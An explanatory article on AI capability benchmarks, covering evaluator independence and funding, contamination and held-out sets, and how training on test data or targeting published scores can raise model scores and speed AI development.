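# AI capability benchmarks: independence from AI companies, and whether publishing test problems speeds up AI progress

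## Capability benchmarks and who makes them

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what an AI system can do. The tasks may be chemistry exam questions, bugs in real software or puzzles on a coloured grid, and the result is usually a single percentage. Developers, the companies and groups that train AI models, publish these percentages in their release announcements. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes customers who choose a model by its scores, investors who fund high scorers, and regulators who have to rely on public signals because they cannot observe a model's capabilities directly.

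Evaluators are the people and organizations that build benchmarks or run them on models. An evaluator may be a university group with no link to the company whose models it tests, or the company itself. Many evaluators are partly independent.

### One problem from the inside

A hypothetical mathematics benchmark includes this problem: How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 or by 10, but not by both? The person who writes the problem also writes a solution. The range contains 166 multiples of 6 and 100 multiples of 10. The 33 multiples of 30 are in both groups, so the writer subtracts 33 from each and enters the result, 166 + 100 − 33 − 33 = 200, in the answer key.

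The benchmark also needs a grader, the code, answer key or judge that decides whether an answer is correct. Here a few lines of code are enough to find the last line of the model's reply, pick out the number and compare it with 200. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes three types of grader. Code is fast and cheap but brittle, and a careless version of this grader would fail a model that wrote "two hundred". A second AI model with a written marking scheme can grade essays, but its grades vary and people have to calibrate it. Human experts are the most reliable, but they are slow and expensive.

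To run the test, the evaluator's software puts the question in a prompt ("solve this and put the answer on the last line"), sends it to the model, stores the reply and passes it to the grader. Models answer differently from one attempt to the next, so evaluators often repeat each question. Suppose the model solves this problem in three of four attempts. Under the simplest rule, the problem contributes 0.75, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Other rules give very different scores for the same model. If each attempt has an independent 0.75 chance of success, the model has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of solving the problem at least once in three tries, but about a 42% chance (0.75³) of solving it all three times.

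The way a benchmark is run can also affect the score. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that builds benchmarks and runs them on new models. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a trial of one open model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, under several prompts and settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could explain with so few questions. The differences were larger on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software projects. There, the choice of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and operates it, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

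Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or tuning to get the best performance a model is capable of. A developer can spend months on this for its own model. An outside evaluator with a week and a small budget may get a lower score from the same model, and a reader who sees only the two scores can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or the evaluator failed to get the model's best performance.

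A benchmark's evaluation data consists of its problems and solutions, the grading code, the transcripts of the model's replies, and the scores.

### What the developer sees

Developers of the strongest models rarely give outsiders the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Evaluators instead use the company's interface, which sends their questions to servers the company runs or rents.

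| Part of the benchmark | Evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Question and prompt | Writes them | Receives them on every run |
| Solution and answer key | Holds them | Receives neither, unless the evaluator shares them |
| Grader | Runs it | Does not receive it, unless the evaluator shares it |
| Model's reply | Receives it, often without the full reasoning | Can record all of it |
| Score | Calculates it | Learns it from the evaluator |
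| Model weights | Has no access | Holds them, and controls which model answers |

Withholding the answer key does little to protect a problem, because a developer that has the question can pay a mathematician to solve it, or run its own model a hundred times and take the most common answer. Protection depends on the company's promise not to keep the problem. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, requires this promise from every company whose models it tests. It still calls the problems it sends out "semi-private", because some may leak over time, and it keeps a separate private set for a few trusted parties.

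In June 2026 Anthropic's terms ruled out a promise of zero data retention for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days to detect misuse that only shows across many requests, even when customers reach the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests. It also describes filters that sent some prompts to a weaker model. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to learn which model they had tested. The retention problem was temporary. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes a later option with the same privacy as zero retention.

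### How a test wears out

Suppose the person who wrote the invented problem posts it on a website with its solution. Developers gather training text from the web, so the next model may be trained on both the problem and its answer, 200. This is contamination, the presence of test problems or solutions in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone intending it, and it lets a model answer from memory a problem meant to test reasoning.

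The usual safeguard is a held-out set of test problems, which the evaluator keeps from developers and uses to check scores on the rest. If a model gets 90% on the public problems and 60% on equally hard held-out ones, it has probably memorised something, or its developer has tuned it too closely to the public set. ARC Prize applies this check to outside submissions. On ARC-AGI-2, whose public and semi-private problems are similarly hard, it accepts a new score only if the two results are within 3 percentage points of each other.

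Benchmarks also stop being useful through saturation, even if their problems never leak. Once the best models all score near the top, their scores no longer show which is better. The host of an Epoch AI podcast said that most current benchmarks stay useful for months, and very good ones for a year or two.

The invented problem could also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. If a developer uses the check for "200" to reward the model, the problem becomes a training environment, which is a task with an automatic grader that determines the reward. The question and the code don't need to change. Developers also buy training environments from suppliers. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said in the same podcast that a developer might happen to buy one that looks a lot like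 a hidden benchmark. The developer's model would then do well on problems it had never seen, and a comparison with the held-out set might show nothing unusual.

### Who makes benchmarks, and who pays

Much of the early work came from universities, and companies have since taken a larger share. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in their 2025 release announcements and reports where the benchmarks' authors worked. Industry accounted for 43.9% of the authors, universities for 39.0%, nonprofits for 10.1% and governments for 0.4%. Among benchmarks published in 2025, the industry share was 49.3%, and it reached 64.5% for the new ones that Western developers highlighted. These figures count authors, so benchmarks with more authors weigh more. They also cover only benchmarks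 that developers chose to advertise, and developers would be less likely to advertise one on which every model looks bad.

University groups rely mostly on research grants. Nonprofits depend on donors, but many also have some tie to the industry. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, and past or present contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but says donors have no influence over its tests or access to its hidden problems. METR, a nonprofit known for measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete, takes no payment from developers but uses their products without paying for all the computing power. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good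 terms with them.

Governments account for very few of the benchmark authors counted, though several now run their own tests of models. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, argues that state evaluators can draw on national-security expertise that others lack.

Commercial testers sell their results, and who buys them matters a good deal. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to its data, and its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* states that the companies it ranks cannot pay for results, changes of method or a listing. Arena ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous replies. It earns its money from an analysis service for businesses, and its customers include the developers whose models it ranks. The Next Web (2026) reported that this service was bringing in $30 million a year by December 2025, and that this figure had more than tripled by June 2026.

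AI developers also write many tests for their own use and publish some of them. They fund this work from their research budgets, which are far larger than anyone else's.

Funding matters more than it used to because good problems have become expensive. Anyone who remembers school mathematics could write the invented problem in ten minutes, but current models easily solve problems like it. A problem they still can't solve usually needs a specialist to write it and other specialists to check it. For GPQA, the larger set from which GPQA Diamond comes, several experts reviewed each question. Experts also tried questions from outside their own fields, to confirm, for example, that even physicists found the chemistry questions hard. Burnham credits this effort with the benchmark's long life of about two years from its release at the end of 2023.

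Even that approach has now stopped working. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that a new reasoning benchmark has to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or human experts who can outperform the model. Giving up any of these takes time and money. Epoch AI's podcast host spoke of a single benchmark costing millions of dollars, and the resulting test can still be partly out of date when it is released. Epoch AI engineer Tom Adamczewski built MirrorCode, a test in which a model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before he released it.

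Running a benchmark costs money as well, and ARC Prize caps its spending at $10,000 per run. Few grants cover this much, while AI developers have the money and an immediate use for the results. OpenAI, for instance, commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from Epoch AI.

### Two questions that pull against each other

A benchmark may be less trustworthy when the company being tested funds it, owns it or controls access to the model. That company might see the test problems early or influence which results are published. The evaluator might also soften its judgments without being asked, because it wants another contract or early access to the next model.

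Evaluators mostly set out to inform the public, but developers can also use hard, well-graded test problems to build stronger models. Anthropic tells engineers in its guide that evaluations speed up development and give researchers a number to improve. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of its projects may advance the state of the art, and says it takes them on because their main purpose is public understanding. For someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast, this is a drawback of publishing good tests, even if every score is reported honestly.

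Publishing a benchmark makes its errors easier to find, but it can also speed up AI progress. Suppose whoever wrote the invented problem forgot to subtract the 33 shared multiples a second time and entered 233 in the answer key. The grader would then fail every model that answers correctly. If the benchmark is public, a reader will probably find the mistake within weeks. Anthropic's guide mentions a real case, in which an audit of Terminal-Bench, a public coding benchmark, found that a model could fail because the tests looked for a file in a location the instructions never gave. But publication also gives every developer the problem, and perhaps a ready-made training environment.

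If the evaluator keeps a benchmark secret, developers can't easily train on it, but errors in the answer key may go uncorrected for years. Outsiders also have to take the evaluator's word for the quality of the problems, the grading and the score. That is easier to accept when the evaluator has no ties to the developer, but expensive benchmarks are the most likely to come with such ties. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined whether secrecy also makes benchmarks last longer, using a set of 60.

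Cryptography can solve part of this problem. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements for outside testing protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (August 2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google DeepMind announced a pilot meant to fix this. They wrote that until then, either the evaluator handed over its prompts or the developer its weights. In the pilot, a Gemini model answers confidential problems inside a sealed computing environment, where Google cannot read the problems and the evaluator cannot read the weights. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, is working on similar methods with the nonprofit OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

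A sealed environment keeps the questions from the developer, but someone outside the evaluator would still have to read the problems to find the 233 errors in the answer key. ARC Prize has three academics review its methods and data security, but they do not check every result.

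## Training on evaluation data

A developer can use a benchmark to build a stronger model in several ways, some of which need much less of the benchmark than others. Training on worked examples needs both problems and solutions. Reinforcement learning usually needs problems and a grader, though one version needs only the problems. A developer can also keep every test problem out of training and use the benchmark's practice examples only to choose which web pages the model trains on.

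### Problems with solutions

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer gives the model problems with their solutions and adjusts its weights to make those solutions more likely. For the invented problem about multiples of 6 and 10, the training text would contain the question, the two subtractions of 33 and the answer, 200.

If the developer trains on the test problems, the model may learn only that a particular answer, such as 200, follows a particular question. Practice on similar problems teaches more. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) notes that a benchmark traditionally came with a large training set, and researchers trained every model on it before running the test. Many benchmarks still have a training set, and developers can use it as they like.

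Finished solutions are poor training data for long tasks, because a completed repair to a program doesn't show how to find the fault. SWE-bench, the software benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes, has a training set of about 19,000 repairs. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* that it lacks the steps that led to each repair. A developer can get such steps by having a stronger model attempt each problem and keeping the attempts that pass the grader, then train a weaker model on the full record of those attempts.

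### Reinforcement learning against the grader

Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked solutions. Suppose a model attempts the invented problem eight times and reaches 200 in three of them. The grader gives those three attempts a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0, for an average of 0.375. In a simplified form of GRPO, a common training method, each attempt becomes more or less likely according to how far its reward is from the average, which is +0.625 for the successes and −0.375 for the failures.

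If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A problem is therefore useful for this kind of training only while the model solves it some of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failed attempt to train a model with 14 billion weights directly on about 280 SWE-bench problems, with a reward of 1 if the software passed its tests and 0 otherwise.

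Large developers filter their problems carefully for this reason. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company gathered several million automatically gradable tasks from open collections, vendors and its own software, and kept nearly one million. It removed tasks that the model almost always or almost never solved. It also removed questions that a strong model answered worse than a weak one, because that pattern suggests a wrong answer key. A key that listed 233 instead of 200 would reward the model for leaving out a subtraction.

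Reflection AI also dropped multiple-choice questions, because a model can earn the reward by guessing. That rule would exclude GPQA's questions as published, so a good benchmark is not necessarily a good training environment.

### Questions without answers

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a developer without the answer key can still train a model on test questions by using the model's most common answer in place of the key. In this method, called test-time reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question 64 times. Attempts that match the most common final answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The model trains on 32 of the attempts, and the next round uses the updated model's most common answer.

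The researchers applied the method to one benchmark at a time, training on its test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students. It rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA Diamond.

They also trained the same model on MATH-500 with the true answers, and the two learning curves were close. For that model and that test, a developer without the answer key would have gained almost as much from training on the problems as one who had it.

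Most of the rewards can be right even when the vote is wrong. Suppose that 10 of the 64 attempts at the invented problem end in 233, 6 end in the correct answer, 200, and the other 48 end in scattered wrong numbers. The vote picks 233, so the rewards are wrong for the first 16 attempts. The other 48 correctly get nothing, which makes 75% of the rewards right. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME, the vote picked the correct answer for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right.

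Those ten undeserved rewards can still harm training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can win a larger share of the vote in each round, and proposes checking answers with software tools. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the reward as reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. More attempts per question would not fully solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by bad luck in a small sample, which more attempts reduce, from cases where the model's usual answer is wrong.

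The method also helps least with the hardest problems. On MATH-500, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 45 percentage points on the easiest of five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest. The method would therefore help little at first on a new benchmark whose problems current models can't solve.

Some of these gains probably have little to do with mathematics. The 1.5-billion-weight model may largely have learned to finish its answers within the researchers' limit of 3,072 tokens (words or parts of words). Its replies to the easiest problems averaged about 2,340 tokens before training and about 620 after. Before training, it also solved 26% of the easiest problems and 22% of the hardest, a much smaller difference than mathematical ability alone would produce.

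Training on one benchmark also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on the others. Memorised answers can't explain that, but a habit of finishing could.

A developer can combine the test questions with other material. *Learning on the Job* (2025) describes a method that searches a large existing collection for the tasks most relevant to a target benchmark and trains on those. When the researchers followed this with majority voting on the test questions, Qwen3-8B got its best results on every mathematics benchmark they tried.

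### Choosing text that resembles the problems

A benchmark can influence a model much earlier, during pretraining, the first stage of training. Pretraining runs on trillions of tokens of mostly web text, which developers filter for quality. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, replaces this vague standard with resemblance to benchmark problems, using a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR).

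BETR starts with more than 14,000 benchmark problems and a sample of 10 million web documents, which is less than 0.1% of the available pool. An existing language model turns each problem and document into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists.

The software then ranks all 10 million documents by their similarity to each problem. A page about counting multiples might rank 40th for the invented problem and six-millionth for a question about whales. BETR scores the page by its best rank, here 40th. If r(i, j) is the rank of document j for problem i, then

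score(j) = max over all i of v(r(i, j)),

where v gives a higher value to a better rank. To reach the top 10% of scores, a page had to be among the closest 200 or so of the 10 million documents for at least one problem. The researchers also tried averaging over all the problems, which favours pages that are fairly close to many of them. Models trained on that selection did worse, with an average score of 58.2% against 62.2%.

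Comparing every document with every problem would take too much computing power, so the researchers used the scored sample to train a classifier, a simple and fast program that predicts from a document's words whether it belongs in the top 10%. They ran the classifier on the whole pool and kept the highest-ranked documents, up to 10% of all tokens. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark problems, so BETR mostly finds related documents rather than copies of the problems.

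To measure the effect, the researchers trained 53 models on each version of the data, more than 500 in all. Each training run used between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic. The researchers tested the models on ten standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and language understanding, then fitted curves that predict the average score from the number of FLOPs.

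The gap between two such curves gives the compute multiplier, or how many times as much computing power a baseline method needs to reach the same score. BETR's multiplier was 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline, the strongest existing filter in the comparison, and 4.7 over unfiltered text. The 2.1 figure covers two large collections of web text, with separate multipliers of 1.8 and 2.5.

If a training run of 10²² FLOPs on text filtered with DCLM-Baseline took 30 days on a cluster and cost $1 million, a developer using BETR's selection instead would reach the same average score after 10²² ÷ 2.1 ≈ 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 14 days and $480,000. A developer who spent the full $1 million with BETR would get a score that would take 63 days with DCLM-Baseline.

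The score itself changes only modestly, because scores rise slowly with computing power. In a larger test, which trained models with seven billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, BETR raised the average score from 64.8% to 66.5% on one collection and from 65.9% to 67.5% on the other.

DCLM-Baseline's developers also used benchmark scores, to choose among candidate examples of good text for their filter. The multiplier of 2.1 therefore measures a developer's gain from targeting benchmarks directly instead of by trial and error.

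#### What BETR needs from a benchmark

The researchers targeted only the benchmarks' training sets and kept the test sets for measurement. Lambada had only a test set, so they reserved a third of it for targeting. As a check, they also tried targeting the test problems, and the average score rose only from 62.3% to 62.4%. An evaluator who hides the test problems but publishes similar practice problems protects the score from memorisation but still provides nearly everything this method needs.

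BETR also worked when the researchers targeted 39 benchmarks other than the ones they tested on. It averaged 65.0% on one collection and 66.6% on the other, against 64.8% and 65.9% for DCLM-Baseline. Beyond the first five, adding more of the 39 steadily improved the results. This suggests that a developer with dozens of public benchmarks loses little if an evaluator keeps another benchmark secret.

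Training models for a narrow set of benchmarks can lower their scores on others. The models trained for the ten standard benchmarks scored 44.2% on the other 39, below the 46.3% for DCLM-Baseline. The trade-off was larger when text was chosen for a single benchmark. Text chosen for PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, produced the best score on PIQA, but the model scored only 27% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%.

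The multiplier may not hold for the largest models. The study covered only English text. It also stopped at pretraining, so the advantage could shrink in later stages of training. Strict filtering also leaves too little text for commercial models, which train on more than 15 trillion tokens. The top 10% of one collection came to 630 billion.

The best share of the text to keep also grew with the size of the training run, from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 30% at 10²³. The largest developers use well over 10²³ FLOPs. If the trend continues, they would keep most of their text and gain less from selecting it.

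### How SWE-bench became a source of training tasks

Developers can copy a benchmark's format without using its problems, and software repair is one example. SWE-bench takes its problems from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. When programmers fix a reported bug, they often submit tests along with the new code. SWE-bench uses the bug report as the question, the accepted fix as the solution, and the tests as the grader. At least one test must fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

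SWE-bench built 2,294 test problems this way from 12 Python software projects. GitHub holds millions of other fixes, so anyone who knows the method can make more problems.

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym by running SWE-bench's own extraction script on other projects and checking the results with its validation script, which left 2,438 tasks from 11 projects. Installing the right software took about 200 hours of human work, or five minutes per task. They then collected 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and trained an open model on them. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

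In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of work by first getting a project running, then using language models and simple scripts to introduce bugs. They kept the bugs that made an existing test fail. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360, less than three cents each, with about 20 hours of human work. Four of them had also co-written SWE-bench.

By 2026, building such tasks was largely automatic. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 33.3 million proposed code changes on GitHub. A model installed each promising project and wrote a test script, and the software accepted the script only if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. A separate check rejected scripts that searched for the text of the fix without running anything. This process produced 807,693 tasks in many programming languages. The researchers,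 most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, used the tasks to train its Qwen models.

| Training set | Tasks | Models whose successful attempts served as examples | Score on SWE-bench Verified, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (2024) | 2,438 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.0% → 20.6% |
| SWE-smith (2025) | 50,137 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.8% → 40.2% |
| SWE-Universe (2026) | 807,693 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50.3% → over 61% |

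The three teams trained different models, so the table can't be used to rank the datasets. The number of tasks is also a poor guide to a dataset's value. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which SWE-smith's data gave slightly worse results than SWE-Gym's, despite having about twenty times as many tasks. In the same paper, training on Scale-SWE, a new collection of real fixes, raised an open model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%.

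These gains mostly helped weaker models catch up with stronger ones. In the SWE-smith experiment, the trained model scored 40.2%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had generated its training examples, scored 58.2% with the same tools. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to get such examples from.

Reinforcement learning removes that limit, because the tests supply the reward. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model this way and raised its score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with other programming languages, from about 32% to 42%. They also used the method on the company's flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reached 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. They don't report that model's score without the new tasks, so it is unclear how much the tasks contributed.

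Other groups have extended this method. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists R2E-Gym, which has more than 8,000 tasks, and *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes SWE-rebench V2, which covers 20 programming languages. *SETA* (2026) does something similar for command-line work, for which Terminal-Bench is the familiar test.

Reflection AI drew candidate tasks for Beam from seven open collections of software tasks, including SWE-Gym, SWE-smith, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. It found open collections most useful early in development. The collections needed heavy filtering for its largest training run, and the company relied more on tasks it bought or generated itself.

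SWE-Gym and SWE-smith excluded the projects in SWE-bench's test set, and Chen and colleagues removed any code changes that overlapped with known benchmarks, so keeping the 2,294 test problems secret would not have prevented this work. SWE-Gym needed the recipe and scripts published with SWE-bench, and bug fixes that were already public. The published test was still useful to all three projects for measuring whether their training worked.

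### Higher scores and higher capability

Training on evaluation data can raise a model's score on one benchmark without making the model more capable. It can also make the model better at the kind of work the benchmark represents, including tasks with different wording, formats and sources. Only this gain in capability brings more powerful AI closer.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed in 2024 how far the two can differ. They tested 56 pretrained models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among models trained with the same computing power, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones, so pretraining seemed to have become much more efficient.

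The researchers suspected that newer models scored higher because they had been trained more for this kind of test. They call this "training on the test task", and it includes adding exam-style questions to the pretraining text or choosing the text by its effect on benchmark scores. To check, they trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the difference between old and new models disappeared.

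Memorised test problems could have produced a similar lead, so the researchers changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. These are usually scored by which of several answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear lead in that format, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed. On MMLU the researchers made the opposite change, and the lead disappeared. So the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but did not necessarily know more.

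After the models had equal practice, the apparent improvement since November 2023 in scores for a given amount of computing power shrank sixfold. The average model also moved almost eight places in the GSM8K rankings.

Training on the test task still has value, because a model that handles mathematics problems without further training is more useful than one that needs 600,000 examples first. On GSM8K, such training also gives the model practice in multi-step reasoning, which is close to the skill the test is meant to measure. But the experiment shows that a short round of training was enough for the older models to make up this part of the newer models' lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to athletes training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

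Developers have since gone much further. In 2025, BETR made choosing text by benchmark score an explicit method, and by 2026 Beam was training on nearly a million graded tasks. Giving models equal practice is now harder. It requires access to each model's weights and a shared supply of suitable problems, but developers keep many of their best tasks private. The sixfold figure describes models from 2024 and earlier, so it does not apply to progress since then.

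#### Tests of a real gain

Many developers search their training data for test problems, which is useful but limited. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark problems for exact copies, near-copies and similar meanings. Reflection AI removes training tasks whose short letter sequences overlap with a test problem's by 80% or more, but acknowledges that this can miss paraphrases and translations. Even a perfect search would rule out only copying. It would not have detected the practice at the test format that gave the newer models their lead on MMLU.

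New problems from a source not used in training are a stronger test. SWE-Gym's result partly meets this standard, because its training and test problems came from different software projects, though both sets used Python and the same format. A SWE-smith experiment shows why the source matters. Yang and colleagues trained their model further on 700 examples from a single project, SymPy. Its score on later SymPy problems rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, while its general performance fell slightly. The test had only 22 problems, so the gain amounts to about two more solved.

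Changing the question format tests whether a model's performance carries over to other formats. A model that answers multiple-choice chemistry questions well should also do well when it has to write the answers itself. An evaluator can run this check on a closed model, without access to its weights or training data.

The most convincing evidence of a real gain in capability is improvement on a kind of task that was missing from the training. Reflection AI used no search or browsing tasks during the first 83% of Beam's reinforcement learning. Between the 27% and 83% marks, Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9. Its software scores also held steady through a phase of training only on mathematics, science and competitive programming. This looks like a real gain, although outsiders have to rely on the company's account of what the training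 contained.

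## Benchmarks as targets for developers and investors

A benchmark can influence AI development even when neither its problems nor anything resembling them enters training. BETR, the method that selects web text by its resemblance to benchmark problems, needed at least the practice questions, but a developer can act on published scores without seeing any questions. If its model is behind a rival's on software tasks, it can move engineers to that work and check whether the next score is higher. Investors and customers see the same scores and may spend more on AI because of them.

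### From a score to faster progress

Suppose a nonprofit publishes a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, and the best model scores 20%. Publishing the benchmark can speed up progress only if a developer learns something from the score that it hadn't learned from its own tests and its customers' complaints, and then puts more people or computing power into spreadsheets. If it takes them from chemistry, its models will get better at spreadsheets sooner but at chemistry later, and overall progress may be no faster. Moving them to software or AI research could speed up overall progress, because models that do this work well can help build their successors.

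A team can use a benchmark for hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a model or its training and keeping the changes that raise the score. It might train one version on more computer code and another on more mathematics, test both and keep the one that scores higher. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a researcher at METR, says that models usually do very poorly on a benchmark at first, then people iterate, and eventually developers saturate it, meaning that their models score close to the maximum. The team needs a new score after every change. It can get one at any time if it has the problems, but may get only a few a year if an evaluator holds them and tests only finished models.

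Some of the gains will be luck. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions of a model, each with an independent 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. The standard deviation of the scores is about 3.5 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score almost 57% on average. Keeping that version raises the team's score without improving its model.

A public number can attract a lot of work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time. They cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. The total speedup was 33-fold, or about 350 successive 1% gains, so at that rate the volunteers put in about 5,600 hours. But the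 speedrun is a contest that people enter to win, and a capability benchmark may not attract as much work.

A benchmark score can also attract investment, which adds to the total effort instead of moving it from one skill to another. This speeds up progress only if investors put in money because of the score that they would otherwise have withheld or invested later, and if the developer is short of money and can turn it into more chips and researchers. If every developer raises more at once and bids for the same chips, part of the money only raises chip prices.

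### METR's time horizon

Much of the argument about these indirect effects concerns METR's time horizon, which the nonprofit introduced in March 2025. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve that can be written as

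p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls with length. With h at four hours and b at 1, a model has a 50% chance on a four-hour task, 80% on a one-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists results of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. Lee thinks the chart did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating.

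The METR chart has reached businesspeople and investors. In *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the measure, Witkin describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly reposting it. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *How AI Is Learning to Stay on the Job* presented it as the chart of the week, then explained why AI systems would need more memory. The newsletter doesn't show that anyone invested because of the chart. As for customers, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a record result of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview would not by itself persuade American companies to hand work over to AI.

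#### The worry and Thomas Kwa's reply

One reader found METR's time horizon very helpful for forecasting, but told METR that it was close to the worst benchmark for developers to optimise. It rewards models for working alone over long periods on tasks similar to those involved in building better AI. The reader accepted that developers run similar tests privately, but thought it was risky to have a famous public number on which companies can compare themselves.

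Keeping the tasks private only partly removes this risk. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published descriptions of its tasks, and that many of those lasting between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could raise its models' time horizon by ordering more training data of those kinds, without seeing any test problems. It could also do so by accident, since developers have other reasons to want models that are good at security and engineering.

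Thomas Kwa, who co-led the project with Ben West, replied in a personal capacity. He granted that METR could hardly draw attention to the measure during a boom without creating some hype, but he thought the project's overall effect was very positive. In his view, companies already believed in self-improving AI and were openly aiming for it, while the public did not know it was feasible within a few years.

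Kwa also said that if the main effect were more investment in self-improving AI, he would expect companies to be asking METR how to make their models more agentic, meaning better at acting on their own. He would also expect business customers to be choosing suppliers by time horizon, and leaked or public company roadmaps to include targets such as 16 hours by the second quarter. He said that being able to plan for the next generation of computer chips probably sped up progress, but that such planning is much harder with time horizons.

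METR's figures support him on that last point. The error range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Under the revised method METR (2026) adopted in January, time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, so this range covers about 11 months of progress. In March, METR (2026) reported that a correction to its statistical model had lowered some recent results by up to 20%. A team whose score rose from 12 to 14 hours after it changed its training would not know whether the change had helped.

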